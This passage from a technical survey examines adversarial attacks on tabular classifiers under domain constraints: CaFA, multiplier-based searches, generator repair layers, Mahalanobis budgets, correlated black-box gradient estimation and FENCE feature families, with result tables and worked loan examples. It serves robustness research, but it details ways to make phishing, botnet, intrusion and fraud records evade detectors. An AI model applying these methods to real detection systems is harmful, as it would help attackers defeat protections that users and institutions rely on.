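All four conditions hold, so the altered record is infeasible. If the solver can change only the instalment, any value from 332 dollars up satisfies the constraint, but the correct instalment is 359 dollars. Comparing the record with a real loan of 10,700 dollars would raise the minimum to 355 dollars, and the mirror-image constraint would set a maximum. The choice of real records for comparison therefore affects how well a true denial constraint excludes impossible records.

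CaFA mines constraints with an existing program, FastADC, and tolerates violations of up to 1%, so one odd record can't eliminate a useful rule. It then ranks the constraints, favouring short ones that the data support well, and keeps the best, along with one or more real records for each.

To keep mining fast, CaFA compares only the same feature in the two records. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that comparisons between different features are mostly meaningless. With this restriction, CaFA couldn't directly express the rule that open accounts must not exceed total accounts in the loan table.

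They measured completeness as the share of real test records that the rules accept. To measure soundness, they changed accepted records to break a rule known in advance and counted how often the mined rules rejected them. The table gives the results for Bank, a dataset of clients from a bank's marketing campaign.

| Mined rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Broken records rejected |
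|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's clauses | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The soundness figures depend on four known rules, not all of which have to be true in reality. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. A mined rule set that rejects a married 40-year-old student counts as a success on this test, although such a client could easily exist.

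### CaFA's search and repair

The attack has three stages. TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, scales each step by the feature's range, rounds integer features, and switches categories according to gradients accumulated over all iterations so far. An ordered feature can change by at most 1/30 of its range, but a category can switch freely. Unlike the ℓ2 budgets used for the loan attacks, this budget would allow a switch from a 36-month to a 60-month loan.

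A second procedure, CWL0, can halve the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it scores each feature by its gradient times its change, divided by its range, and freezes the feature with the lowest score.

In the third stage, the Z3 solver repairs the record. Like the method of Sheatsley and colleagues, CaFA first frees the features that satisfy the fewest rules on their own. It then uses binary search to find the smallest number of free features that allows a solution. Binary search works because each larger set of free features contains the smaller ones, so a solution with three free features still works with four.

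Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on the Phishing and Bank datasets and on Adult, a census table for predicting income. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test records, averaged over three runs against a neural network. Each cell gives the results before and after the solver, in that order.

| Dataset | Satisfies the rules | Changes the decision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 49.6, 93.3 | 94.0, 63.5 | 47.4, 58.5 |
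| Bank | 16.2, 66.4 | 78.1, 44.7 | 16.0, 27.3 |
| Adult | 20.8, 61.7 | 87.5, 65.2 | 20.4, 32.4 |

The solver raised feasible success on all three tables, unlike the solver that undid every PGD result on the botnet data. It still reversed many of the decisions the attack had changed, because it searches for any values that satisfy the rules, without using the model.

The next table compares the feasible success of different attacks, in percent.

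| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then solver | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA without CWL0 | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA with CWL0 | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

PGD and C-PGD are weak baselines here. Both had an ℓ∞ budget of 100, which is very large for normalised features, although Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose the settings to maximise feasible success. MoEvA2 is a fairer comparison, and CaFA also beat it in attacks on TabNet, by 5 to 13 percentage points across all three datasets.

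On Phishing, CWL0 raised feasible success from 19.3% to 47.4% before the solver ran, and it also increased the number of records that satisfied the rules afterward. But fewer records stayed misclassified after the repair, 63.5% compared with 78.5% without CWL0. Changing only the most important features may leave a record barely misclassified, so that a small repair reverses the decision.

The repair may also exceed the budget. On Phishing, the largest change to any feature in the records that succeeded against TabNet averaged 0.05 of the feature's range, above the limit of 1/30. The solver probably limits only its own changes, not the total distance from the original record.

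### How the rules change the measured robustness

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran CaFA with Valiant's clauses instead of denial constraints. The table gives the feasible success rate, in percent, under each set of rules.

| Rules | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's clauses | 87.6 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| Denial constraints | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

On Bank, the feasible success rate is more than three times as high under a set of rules that catches only 7.9% of deliberately broken records as it is under the denial constraints. The first rate overstates the model's true vulnerability because the set misses rules. The second may understate it, because the denial constraints reject 11.7% of real clients and so include false rules.

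The Phishing result also weakens Sheatsley and colleagues' conclusion that mined rules protect models. Even PGD, once tuned, reached 67.1% under Valiant's clauses. Ben-Tov and colleagues trained their own model and grouped continuous values differently, so the experiments aren't identical, but the earlier figure of 60% evidently depended heavily on the choice of attacks.

They also tried to turn the altered feature values for 11 phishing websites into working pages. They succeeded for about 55% of the sites, and enforcing the denial constraints gave no improvement over CWL0 alone. The mined rules included coarse relations, such as the number of digits in an address never exceeding its length, but not subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of links, such as two proportions that can't add up to more than 1. Denial constraints of this form contain no sums, so they can only approximate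 a limit on the total.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Across the same three tables and five image datasets, it found that kernel machines were more robust overall without any special training. If two models are tested under the same mined rules, errors in the rules should affect their ranking less than their absolute scores. But CaFA, which depends on gradients, was the only attack used on the tables. On images, the researchers also ran a gradient-free attack to check that uninformative gradients weren't hiding a weakness.

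### Multipliers instead of a solver

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) search without a solver for the smallest change $\delta$ that misleads the model and satisfies every rule $g_j(x+\delta) \le b_j$. Let $v_j = g_j(x+\delta) - b_j$, which is positive when the change breaks rule $j$. Each rule has a multiplier $\lambda_j$ and a penalty weight $\rho_j$.

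To derive the updates, write the rule as an equation, $v_j + s_j = 0$, where $s_j \ge 0$ is the spare room. The augmented Lagrangian adds a linear and a squared term for each equation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \sum_j \Big(\lambda_j (v_j+s_j) + \tfrac{\rho_j}{2}(v_j+s_j)^2\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_j$ to zero gives $s_j = -v_j - \lambda_j/\rho_j$, or $s_j = 0$ if that is negative. Either way, $v_j + s_j = \max(v_j, -\lambda_j/\rho_j)$. A gradient step of size α on the perturbation, followed by an upward step on each multiplier, then gives

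$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\Big(\delta + \sum_j \max(0,\ \lambda_j + \rho_j v_j)\,\nabla g_j\Big), \qquad \lambda_j \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_j + \rho_j v_j).$$

The wrong decision is one more condition in the sum, with its own multiplier and weight.

Suppose a search has raised the loan record's open accounts from 9 to 12 and left total accounts at 10. Dividing the excess of 2 by 50, as before, gives $v = 0.04$. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 10 and α = 0.01, the factor in front of the rule's gradient is 0.5 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.9. If we ignore the term for the model's decision, the step gives about 11.5 open accounts and 10.5 total, so $v$ falls to 0.021. The multiplier rises to 0.5 + 10 × 0.021 = 0.71, and the factor for the next step is 0.93, slightly higher than before even though the violation has almost halved.

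With a fixed squared penalty, the factor would be only $\rho v$, so it would fall from 0.4 to 0.21. If the attack's other aims push against the rule with a constant force of 2, that penalty balances them at $v = 0.2$, where the rule is still broken. A multiplier keeps growing until it supplies the full force of 2, so the search can settle at $v = 0$. Nishad and colleagues also multiply $\rho_j$ by a constant at intervals while rule $j$ remains broken, up to a maximum such as 10,000.

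The method does not guarantee a feasible result when the model is a neural network, so only results that pass the rules are counted. It also needs differentiable rules, so it cannot handle whole numbers or one-hot categories.

They tested the attack on the LCLD loan data, two network-traffic datasets (IDS and IoMT, which covers medical devices), and sensor readings from a water-treatment plant (SWaT) and a water-distribution system (WADI). The table gives feasible success in percent at an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. The longer MoEvA2 runs also used a population of 640 instead of 64.

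| Attack | LCLD | IDS | IoMT | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 300 iterations | 0 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 32.8 | 1.0 |
| MoEvA2, 300 iterations | 19.4 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 3.8 |
| Multipliers, 300 iterations | 45.2 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 25.6 |
| MoEvA2, 625 iterations | 69.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 28.0 |
| Multipliers, 625 iterations | 56.6 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 90.4 | 28.8 |

The multiplier attack clearly beats MoEvA2 only in the shorter runs. In the longer runs, MoEvA2 does better on the loans table and the two roughly tie on the others. However, each MoEvA2 iteration took about six times as long as a multiplier attack iteration on loans, and 73 to 108 times as long on the other tables. Both attacks ran on a CPU without GPU acceleration because MoEvA2 doesn't support parallel computation.

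Nishad and colleagues also used the method to find a single change that misleads the model on many records. On IoMT, their change succeeded on 75.4% of new records and took 3.6 seconds to compute. ConAML, an earlier attack that enforces linear rules, succeeded on 35.1% and took 416 seconds. On loans, their change succeeded on only 2.9%. The instalment equation probably explains this, since adding 500 dollars to every loan requires a different increase in the instalment for each combination of rate and term. These tests started from normal records, so success on the traffic and sensor tables meant causing a false alarm rather than hiding an attack.

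SWaT and WADI had no written rules in these experiments. Nishad and colleagues looked for weights $c$ that make the weighted sum $x \cdot c$ close to zero for every normal training record $x$. An altered record passes if its sum is at most one standard deviation above the training average. On SWaT, the average size of the sum was 0.010 for normal test records and 0.169 for anomalous ones, so the rule helps distinguish the two.

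But a single inequality misses a lot. It has no lower limit, so a record with a very negative sum passes. Nishad and colleagues suggest adding several such relations together to get $c$, but then an error of +1 in one relation can cancel an error of −1 in another. The 91.2% feasible success on SWaT was therefore measured against one loose rule, and many of the altered readings may be physically impossible. The limit can also exclude real readings, since about 16% of normal records would break it if the sums were Gaussian.

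### A repair layer inside a generator

The attacks described so far run a new search for each record. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, instead train a generator that takes a record and returns an altered one in a single pass. Training rewards the generator for misleading the target model and penalises large changes. A final layer repairs the output so that it always satisfies a given set of linear inequalities.

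The layer goes through the features in a chosen order and moves each one as little as the rules require, given the features it has already fixed. In the earlier record with 14 open accounts out of 10, handling open accounts first keeps them at 14 and raises total accounts to 14, while handling total accounts first keeps them at 10 and lowers open accounts to 10. Neither order gives the projection, which sets both to 12. The layer must also account for what the rules imply together. For example, if total accounts can't exceed 12 and open accounts come first, the layer must lower open accounts to 12, or no valid total will remain.

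Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random order and tested four generators against three neural networks on four tables: URL and WIDS (both also used to test CAPGD), Heloc (credit lines) and FSP (faulty steel plates). Applying the layer only to finished outputs raised feasible success in 38 of 48 cases, by up to 62 percentage points. Including it in training raised feasible success in 37 cases.

Some of this gain doesn't come from successful attacks, because the success rate includes records the model already got wrong. For example, with a generator called CTGAN, the layer raised success against one network from 1% to 19% on WIDS and from 18% to 28% on Heloc. The higher rates equal the network's error rates on unaltered records, so the layer may simply have made nearly unchanged records feasible again.

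In a few cases the layer lowered attack success. With WGAN, the best generator, including the layer in training lowered success on URL from 73% to 52% against one network and from 32% to 15% against another. Applying it only to finished outputs gave rates of 73% and 34%. Including it in training also made training take up to 4.7 times as long, while generating the altered records took at most 0.12 seconds longer.

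Against TabTransformer on Heloc, the best WGAN version had a success rate of 95%, compared with 38% for CAPGD and 100% for MOEVA. On WIDS, none of the generators exceeded the models' ordinary error rates. CAPGD and MOEVA succeeded on 41% to 64% of records there, so the generators' low rates are due more to weak generators than to robust models.

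## Correlated features: how dependence changes the budget and the search

A loan's instalment follows exactly from its amount, rate and term, so a record with any other instalment is impossible. Loan amounts tend to rise with income, but a well-paid applicant can still ask for 2,000 dollars, and the lender's system accepts the unusual record.

The instalment equation belongs in $R$ because it is a domain rule, but the link between income and amount does not, because it is a statistical correlation that some real records don't follow. An evaluator can still use correlations in the budget, by counting a change as small when it follows the pattern of the data, or in the search, by drawing candidates that follow that pattern. Using them in the budget matters more, because the budget determines which attacks count.

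### A budget shaped by the data

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features and $\delta = x' - x$ the change to a record. A Mahalanobis budget of $r$ allows every change with

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \le r.$$

This example uses two features with a correlation of 0.95, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the size of three changes under both distances.

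| Change | ℓ2 distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both features rise by 1 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| The first rises by 1, the second stays | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| The first rises by 1, the second falls by 1 | 1.41 | 6.32 |

The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances of the data along the long and short axes of the point cloud. Here they are 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 in the direction where both features rise together and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The budget allows a move of up to $r$ times the square root of each eigenvalue, which is 1.40$r$ in the first direction and 0.22$r$ in the second, whereas an ℓ2 budget allows the same distance in every direction.

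### The best step

Suppose the loss is linear with gradient $g$. To find the change that raises it most, write Σ as $AA^\top$ and substitute $\delta = Az$. This is whitening: in the coordinates $z$ the data have unit variance in every direction and no correlation, and the budget becomes $\lVert z\rVert_2 \le r$. The loss rises by $g^\top A z$, which is largest when $z$ points along $A^\top g$. Converting back gives

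$$\delta^\star = \frac{r\,\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma g}}, \qquad g^\top\delta^\star = r\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma g}.$$

The ℓ2 step is $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which changes only features that the model uses. The Mahalanobis step also changes features correlated with them. If the model uses only the first feature, so that $g = (1, 0)$, the Mahalanobis step is $r(1, 0.95)$. Changing the second feature does not affect the loss, but it keeps the record consistent with the correlation, which allows a larger change in the first feature within the same budget.

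The square root in the gain is the standard deviation of the linear score $g^\top x$ across the data. A Mahalanobis budget of $r$ therefore lets an attacker shift any linear score by up to $r$ of that score's standard deviations, whichever features the model uses.

Projection onto this budget is easy to get wrong. The table compares two corrections of a proposed change of (1, 0) with the best step, for $r = 1$.

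| Method | Change | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the proposed change until it fits | (0.31, 0) | 0.31 |
| Replace it with the nearest allowed change | (0.61, 0.33) | 0.61 |
| Best step | (1.00, 0.95) | 1.00 |

Shrinking a change towards the origin gives the nearest point of an ℓ2 ball, but not of an ellipse. True projection onto an ellipse multiplies the part of the change along an axis with variance $s$ by $s/(s+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the one number that puts the result on the boundary. With a linear loss, repeated steps with true projection converge to the best change. With shrinking, the change stays in the direction of the gradient however many steps are taken, so it achieves 31% of the possible gain.

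Exact linear rules are a limiting case. If one column always equals the sum of two others, the data never vary in a way that breaks the equation. Σ then has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, but the formula for $\delta^\star$ still works because it uses only Σ. The product $\Sigma g$ has no component in a direction with zero variance, so the step preserves the equation even if nobody specified it as a constraint. With fewer records than features, though, the estimated Σ also has zero eigenvalues that reflect only a shortage of data.

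### Sampling correlated changes

Rejection sampling is inefficient when the ellipse is narrow. The smallest ball that contains the two-feature budget has radius 1.40$r$, and the ellipse fills $\sqrt{0.05/1.95}$, or 16%, of it. With ten such pairs, uncorrelated with one another, the share falls to $0.16^{10}$, about 10⁻⁸, so each accepted change takes roughly 90 million draws.

Whitening removes the waste. The search draws $z$ uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ and returns $Az$, which always meets the budget. For the pair, this amounts to

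$$\delta_1 = z_1, \qquad \delta_2 = 0.95\,z_1 + 0.31\,z_2.$$

The draws are uniform over the ellipse because a linear map scales the area of every region by the same factor. Value ranges, whole numbers and one-hot categories must still be handled separately.

Correlation can also help random noise to pass a set of rules. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that if the changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, then for any limits $c_i$

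$$P\big(|\delta_1| \le c_1, \dots, |\delta_k| \le c_k\big) \;\ge\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} P\big(|\delta_i| \le c_i\big).$$

The right side is the acceptance rate for independent noise with the same variances. For two features with unit variance and limits of 1, independent noise stays within both limits 47% of the time, while noise with a correlation of 0.95 does so 62% of the time. For ten such pairs, the rates are 0.05% and 0.86%.

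The inequality applies only to rules that are symmetric around no change. A pair of one-sided rules, such as "neither feature may fall", accepts 25% of draws when the features are independent, 45% when their correlation is 0.95 and 5% when it is −0.95. Correlation can also raise or lower the acceptance rate for rules that combine features. If the difference between the two changes must stay within 0.5, a correlation of 0.95 raises the rate from 28% to 89%. If their sum must stay within 0.5, the same correlation lowers the rate from 28% to 20%.

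### Training with non-uniform budgets

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, tested whether budgets shaped by the data make adversarial training more useful. They replaced the usual budget $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$ with $\lVert\Omega\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$ and tried several matrices Ω. Some allowed larger changes to features that correlate strongly with the label or contribute most to predictions. Others produced a Mahalanobis budget, using the covariance of either the whole training set or only the class the attacker wants to imitate. The researchers matched the average ℓ2 length of the training changes across methods, so that none had an advantage in size.

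The researchers then tested the models on altered records from other attacks. On 135 features extracted from PDF files, a model with ordinary training detected 11.1% of the altered malicious records. Training with an ℓ2 budget raised this to 87.4%, and training with the Mahalanobis budget for the target class raised it to 92.9%, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered files. On German credit data, every non-uniform budget beat the ℓ2 budget at every size, but the test set had only 155 altered records, and the researchers had dropped the unordered categories.

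The third application used a dataset of Twitter accounts, some belonging to spammers, with 31 numerical features for each account. Here Erdemir and colleagues also ran standard attacks that ignore correlation. The table gives the percentage of altered spam records that each model still caught.

| Training budget | Average training change | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | Carlini and Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
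| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 24.1 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.1 | 28.7 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 81.3 | 61.9 | 88.8 |

The Mahalanobis budget gives the best results in every comparison, but the attacks ran with default settings and look weak. DeepFool has no distance limit and should nearly always succeed when aimed directly at a model. A detection rate of 88.8% suggests that it stopped early or that the researchers generated the records using a different model.

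Their theoretical argument is that a small Mahalanobis distance makes a change "consistent" with the data. A change is γ-consistent if its density under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ is at least γ. Taking the logarithm of that density shows that every change within a budget of $r$ is γ-consistent for

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{-r^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}.$$

This concerns only the change, so a consistent change can still make an already unusual record more unusual. By the triangle inequality, the new record's distance from the average is at most the original's plus $r$.

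The search used in training is also weaker than the budget allows. Erdemir and colleagues take ordinary gradient steps and then shrink the total change until it fits the budget, which they describe as projection. As written, their formula makes each change to a training input a weighted sum of gradients, and the covariance affects only the weights and the path. The search therefore can't change a correlated feature that the model ignores, even when doing so would help. Training with true projection, or in whitened coordinates, would test the idea better.

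### When ℓ2 and the data disagree

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) shows exactly why the shape of the budget matters to a trained model in a simple case, where two classes have Gaussian data with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because of the inverse, it gives great weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, since even a small shift there is informative.

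In their first theorem, an adversary changes each record to raise the model's loss (the negative log-likelihood of the record) and pays a penalty with weight $C$ for the ℓ2 size of the change. The loss rises, up to a constant factor, by

$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C s_i}{C s_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of Σ and $C$ exceeds $1/s_i$ for all of them. The formula comes from multiplying the record's deviation from its class mean by $Cs_i/(Cs_i-1)$ in each direction, which is the adversary's best move when the penalty grows with the square of the change.

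With $C = 40$, two uncorrelated features with unit variance give a total of 0.10. The pair with correlation 0.95 gives 3.03, about 29 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the direction with variance 0.05. By the theorem, the minimum for a given total variance occurs when all the eigenvalues are equal. The vulnerability thus comes from a mismatch between the ℓ2 distance, which weights all directions equally, and the data's Mahalanobis distance.

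A second theorem describes training against an ℓ2 adversary. The model still learns the correct means, but replaces each variance $s$ with

$$\frac{s}{2} + k + \sqrt{ks + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $k$ tends to grow with the budget. For $k = 0.1$, the variance of 0.05 becomes 0.20 and the variance of 1.95 becomes 2.15. The factor that the classifier applies across the correlation, the inverse of the variance, falls from 20 to 5, while the factor along it barely changes. The model gives up much of an informative signal because an ℓ2 adversary could reverse it.

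A Mahalanobis budget would avoid this loss. In whitened coordinates all the variances are equal, so training inflates them equally and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. But if an attacker can move the two features apart, the ℓ2-trained model's lower reliance on their difference is justified.

Real images seem to fit the account. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018) computed the covariance of the changes that PGD, FGSM and DeepFool made to CIFAR-10 images. Correlations between pixels weakened much faster with distance in these changes than in the images, so the attacks were using fine patterns that real images contain only faintly. The theorems of Ilyas and colleagues cover only Gaussian classes. Their experiments on images support the broader claim that models rely on such signals, but they don't test the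 formula.

### Correlated gradients and fewer queries

In a black-box attack, the useful correlation may be in the gradient rather than the inputs. Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, found that an image classifier's gradient has similar values at neighbouring pixels. Their attack estimates this correlation and uses it to infer the parts of the gradient that its queries have not measured. Attacks that use Perlin noise or low-frequency subspaces exploit the same smoothness, but with patterns chosen in advance.

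Suppose the gradient entries at two pixels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.95, and we learn from a query that the first is 1. The best estimate of the second is 0.95, with a remaining variance of 0.0975. Without the correlation, the estimate would be 0 with a variance of 1. The full method assumes that the gradient $g$ is Gaussian with mean zero and inverse covariance Λ, a model called a Gaussian Markov random field.

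1. Fit Λ once, from ten separate images with ten probes each on ImageNet. Λ typically has only three or four parameters, such as one value shared by all pixels and another shared by all pairs of neighbouring pixels.
2. Query the model's loss at several points around the image to be attacked, moving along smooth wave patterns. Let the rows of $X$ be these moves and $\ell$ the resulting changes in loss.
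3. Estimate the gradient as $\hat g = (\Lambda + X^\top X/\sigma^2)^{-1} X^\top \ell/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the measurements.
4. Change every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$.

A covariance matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image has 22.7 billion entries, too many to decompose directly. Because Λ applies the same weights around every pixel, multiplying by it is a convolution, which a fast Fourier transform can compute in about $N^2 \log N$ operations for an image $N$ pixels wide, instead of $N^6$. The queries add only a small correction, whose matrix has one column per query.

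Sahu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. NES estimates gradients from random directions, Bandits reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, and Parsimonious searches over blocks of pixels. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
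|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5%, 453 | 55.7%, 464 | 45.0%, 448 |
| NES with smooth patterns | 84.4%, 395 | 70.5%, 406 | 53.6%, 418 |
| Bandits | 85.8%, 141 | 77.5%, 190 | 68.4%, 204 |
| Parsimonious | 99.1%, 165 | 97.3%, 179 | 79.9%, 254 |
| Random field | 95.2%, 57 | 92.0%, 84 | 75.0%, 170 |

The random field needed the fewest queries on average on all three models, though Parsimonious succeeded more often. The averages include only successful attacks, which makes a method that fails on hard images look more efficient, so the two are easier to compare by success rate at a fixed query limit. Below about 450 queries, the random field had the higher success rate. Smooth patterns account for part of the gain, as the second row shows. On MNIST, a version of the attack without correlations did consistently worse than white-box FGSM, while the full version overtook FGSM after about 75 queries.

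Sahu and colleagues rely on neighbouring pixels behaving alike, but the columns of a table have no spatial order. However, a table with 100 columns has only 5,050 distinct covariances, so an evaluator could estimate them without a grid or a Fourier transform.

### Feature families

When features depend on each other exactly, a search can change them together. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) groups dependent features into families. The search changes each family's representative feature first, then an update function recomputes the others. In the loan record, the amount would be the representative of a family that includes the instalment.

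1. Compute the gradient for every changeable feature and pick the feature with the largest.
2. If it belongs to no family, take a gradient step and project onto the ℓ2 budget.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the representative along its gradient and update the other members.
4. If the record is now outside the budget, halve the representative's step and update the family again, until it fits.
5. Take the chosen feature off the list and repeat until the decision changes or the iterations run out.

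Step 4 avoids the conflict between repair and projection in C-PGD and CAPGD. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 0.1 on the usual scale, and a step raises the amount from 10,000 to 16,000 dollars. With the matching instalment, the distance is 0.18. Halving the step gives 13,000 dollars with its matching instalment, at a distance of 0.09. This record satisfies the equation and stays within the budget, but leaves a tenth of the budget unused.

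The update functions cover ranges, ratios, one-hot categories, fixed sums, quotients, and the order of minimum, average and maximum. The evaluator has to define the families for each application, and feasibility is guaranteed only to the extent that those definitions are accurate.

Like other repairs, choosing a direction from the representative feature's own gradient ignores the features that move with that feature. Raising the loan by 4,000 dollars raises the amount by 0.10 and the instalment by 0.066 on the common scale. If a model's estimate of risk falls by 1 per unit of amount and rises by 2 per unit of instalment, the amount's gradient alone implies that a larger loan lowers the estimated risk, but the two changes together raise it.

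Chernikova and Oprea tested the method on CTU-13, with 432 changeable features in 17 families, one family per port. The attack succeeded on 99% of the botnet records at an ℓ2 distance of 16, while two baselines that chose features at random did poorly. The probability that the model ranked a botnet record above a legitimate one was 0.98 without an attack and still 0.93 at a distance of 8, so an evaluation that stopped there would have made the model look robust. The probability then fell to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12.

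C-PGD and CAPGD found no feasible examples on the same kind of table. The models, scales and budgets differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attack family, but it shows that gradients can be useful on CTU-13.

Updating feature families takes time. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.95 seconds per example for FENCE and 0.12 for PGD. They asked whether a defender could save that time by training on infeasible PGD examples. This protected the model effectively against FENCE in botnet detection, but helped little or not at all for malware and text. The difference seems to depend on whether the infeasible changes are similar in direction and size to the feasible ones.

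### Primary features

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) model dependence using primary features, whose values limit the values other features can take. In network traffic data, the protocol is primary and the service is secondary, because each service occurs with only some protocols. The researchers learned these limits from data, so the search may combine a protocol with a feature if at least one training record does. The team later turned to mining logical clauses to find such limits.

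The search changes one influential feature at a time and resolves conflicts as they arise. If it switches a UDP record to a service that occurs only with TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP, sets every column that never occurs with TCP to zero, and from then on changes only columns that can occur with TCP. These extra changes count towards the distance, which is the number of columns changed.

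On NSL-KDD, the learned limits allow 112 columns with TCP but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP. Yet in one run, the search made the model label 99% to 100% of the attacked records in each class as benign by changing an average of about four of the 123 columns. When the search could change only five randomly chosen features, about half the attacks still succeeded. Success rates were above 95% on both traffic tables and images, and Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints don't appear to make a domain robust.

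In later work on mined clauses, the team reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The earlier limits are much looser, since a single record is enough to permit a pairing, and they do not test whether two secondary features can occur together. The model was also weak, labelling 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in that run as benign before anyone changed them.

### Rules that pairwise correlations miss

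C-IFGSM, which Tian and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to preserve the dependence between features by using their correlations. According to Simonetto and colleagues, it puts the correlations into a constraint matrix and multiplies this entry by entry with the sign of the gradient. The product sets the direction and size of each change. Each matrix entry covers only two features, so Dyrmishi and colleagues consider the method's results realistic only where no rule links more than two.

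One of the feature families that Chernikova and Oprea used contains fractions that must add up to 1. If there are four such fractions, with equal variances and the same correlation between every pair, that correlation is −1/3. Each correlation looks weak, even though the four features together satisfy an exact equation. With ten fractions, the correlations shrink to −1/9, but the equation is still exact.

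The full covariance matrix contains this rule. Suppose the four fractions are standardised and a model uses only the first. Then $\Sigma g$ is (1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3), which sums to zero, so moving in this direction preserves the total. A method loses this information when it treats each pair of features separately instead of multiplying by the whole matrix.

Even the full covariance matrix may not capture non-linear rules. For example, two independent columns may each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, while a third is 1 only if exactly one of the first two is. Every pair of columns is independent, so all the correlations are zero, yet any two columns determine the third. The columns that Simonetto and colleagues added as a defence had this form. A Mahalanobis budget treats the three columns as unrelated, whereas a family with an update function handles them together.

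*Shapes are not enough* (2026) introduces CONSERVAttack, an attack on classifiers of data such as particle collisions. The basic version preserves the Pearson correlations between features, and a stricter version preserves their distance correlations. Distance correlation detects any dependence between two variables, including non-linear kinds that leave the Pearson correlation at zero. The stricter version made adversarial examples harder to find. It also has to recompute the distance correlation in full for every candidate, which took so long that the researchers severely limited the number of examples.

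Distance correlation would still miss the three-column rule if it were applied to one pair of columns at a time. Correlation is also a property of a whole dataset, so preserving it doesn't make each record plausible. One record can depart far from the pattern if other records offset it.

### Must an attacker stay where data are common?

A fraudster needs a record that the system accepts and the model misclassifies, but the record doesn't have to be typical. A rare combination of feature values may work better than a common one because the model was trained on few examples like it. If the budget excludes rare combinations, a model can therefore be certified as robust and still be easy to attack.

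In the two-feature example, suppose a model uses the difference between the features and a record is 0.4 away from the decision threshold. With $r = 1$, a Mahalanobis budget allows the difference to change by at most 0.32, so the record counts as safe, even though raising the first feature alone by half a standard deviation would change the decision.

The error is worst when the attacker controls only one of two correlated features. A loan applicant can change the amount requested but not a credit bureau's figures. If the mask freezes the second feature, the budget allows the first to move by only 0.31$r$, although the applicant may find a larger change just as easy. The limit is this tight because the budget penalises changing one feature without the correlated change in the other, and the mask prevents that second change.

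One reply is that unusual records attract attention. *TabAttackBench* (2025) measures how unusual each altered record is by its Mahalanobis distance from the data, and flags it as an outlier if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the square root of a chi-squared critical value with one degree of freedom per feature. At the 5% level, it is 2.45 for two features and 5.60 for twenty. In the example, moving a record from (1, 1) to (2, 2) gives a distance of 2.03, which is below the threshold, while moving it to (2, 0), a change of the same ℓ2 length, gives 6.41 and gets it flagged. The chi-squared values assume Gaussian data, and one-hot columns are not Gaussian.

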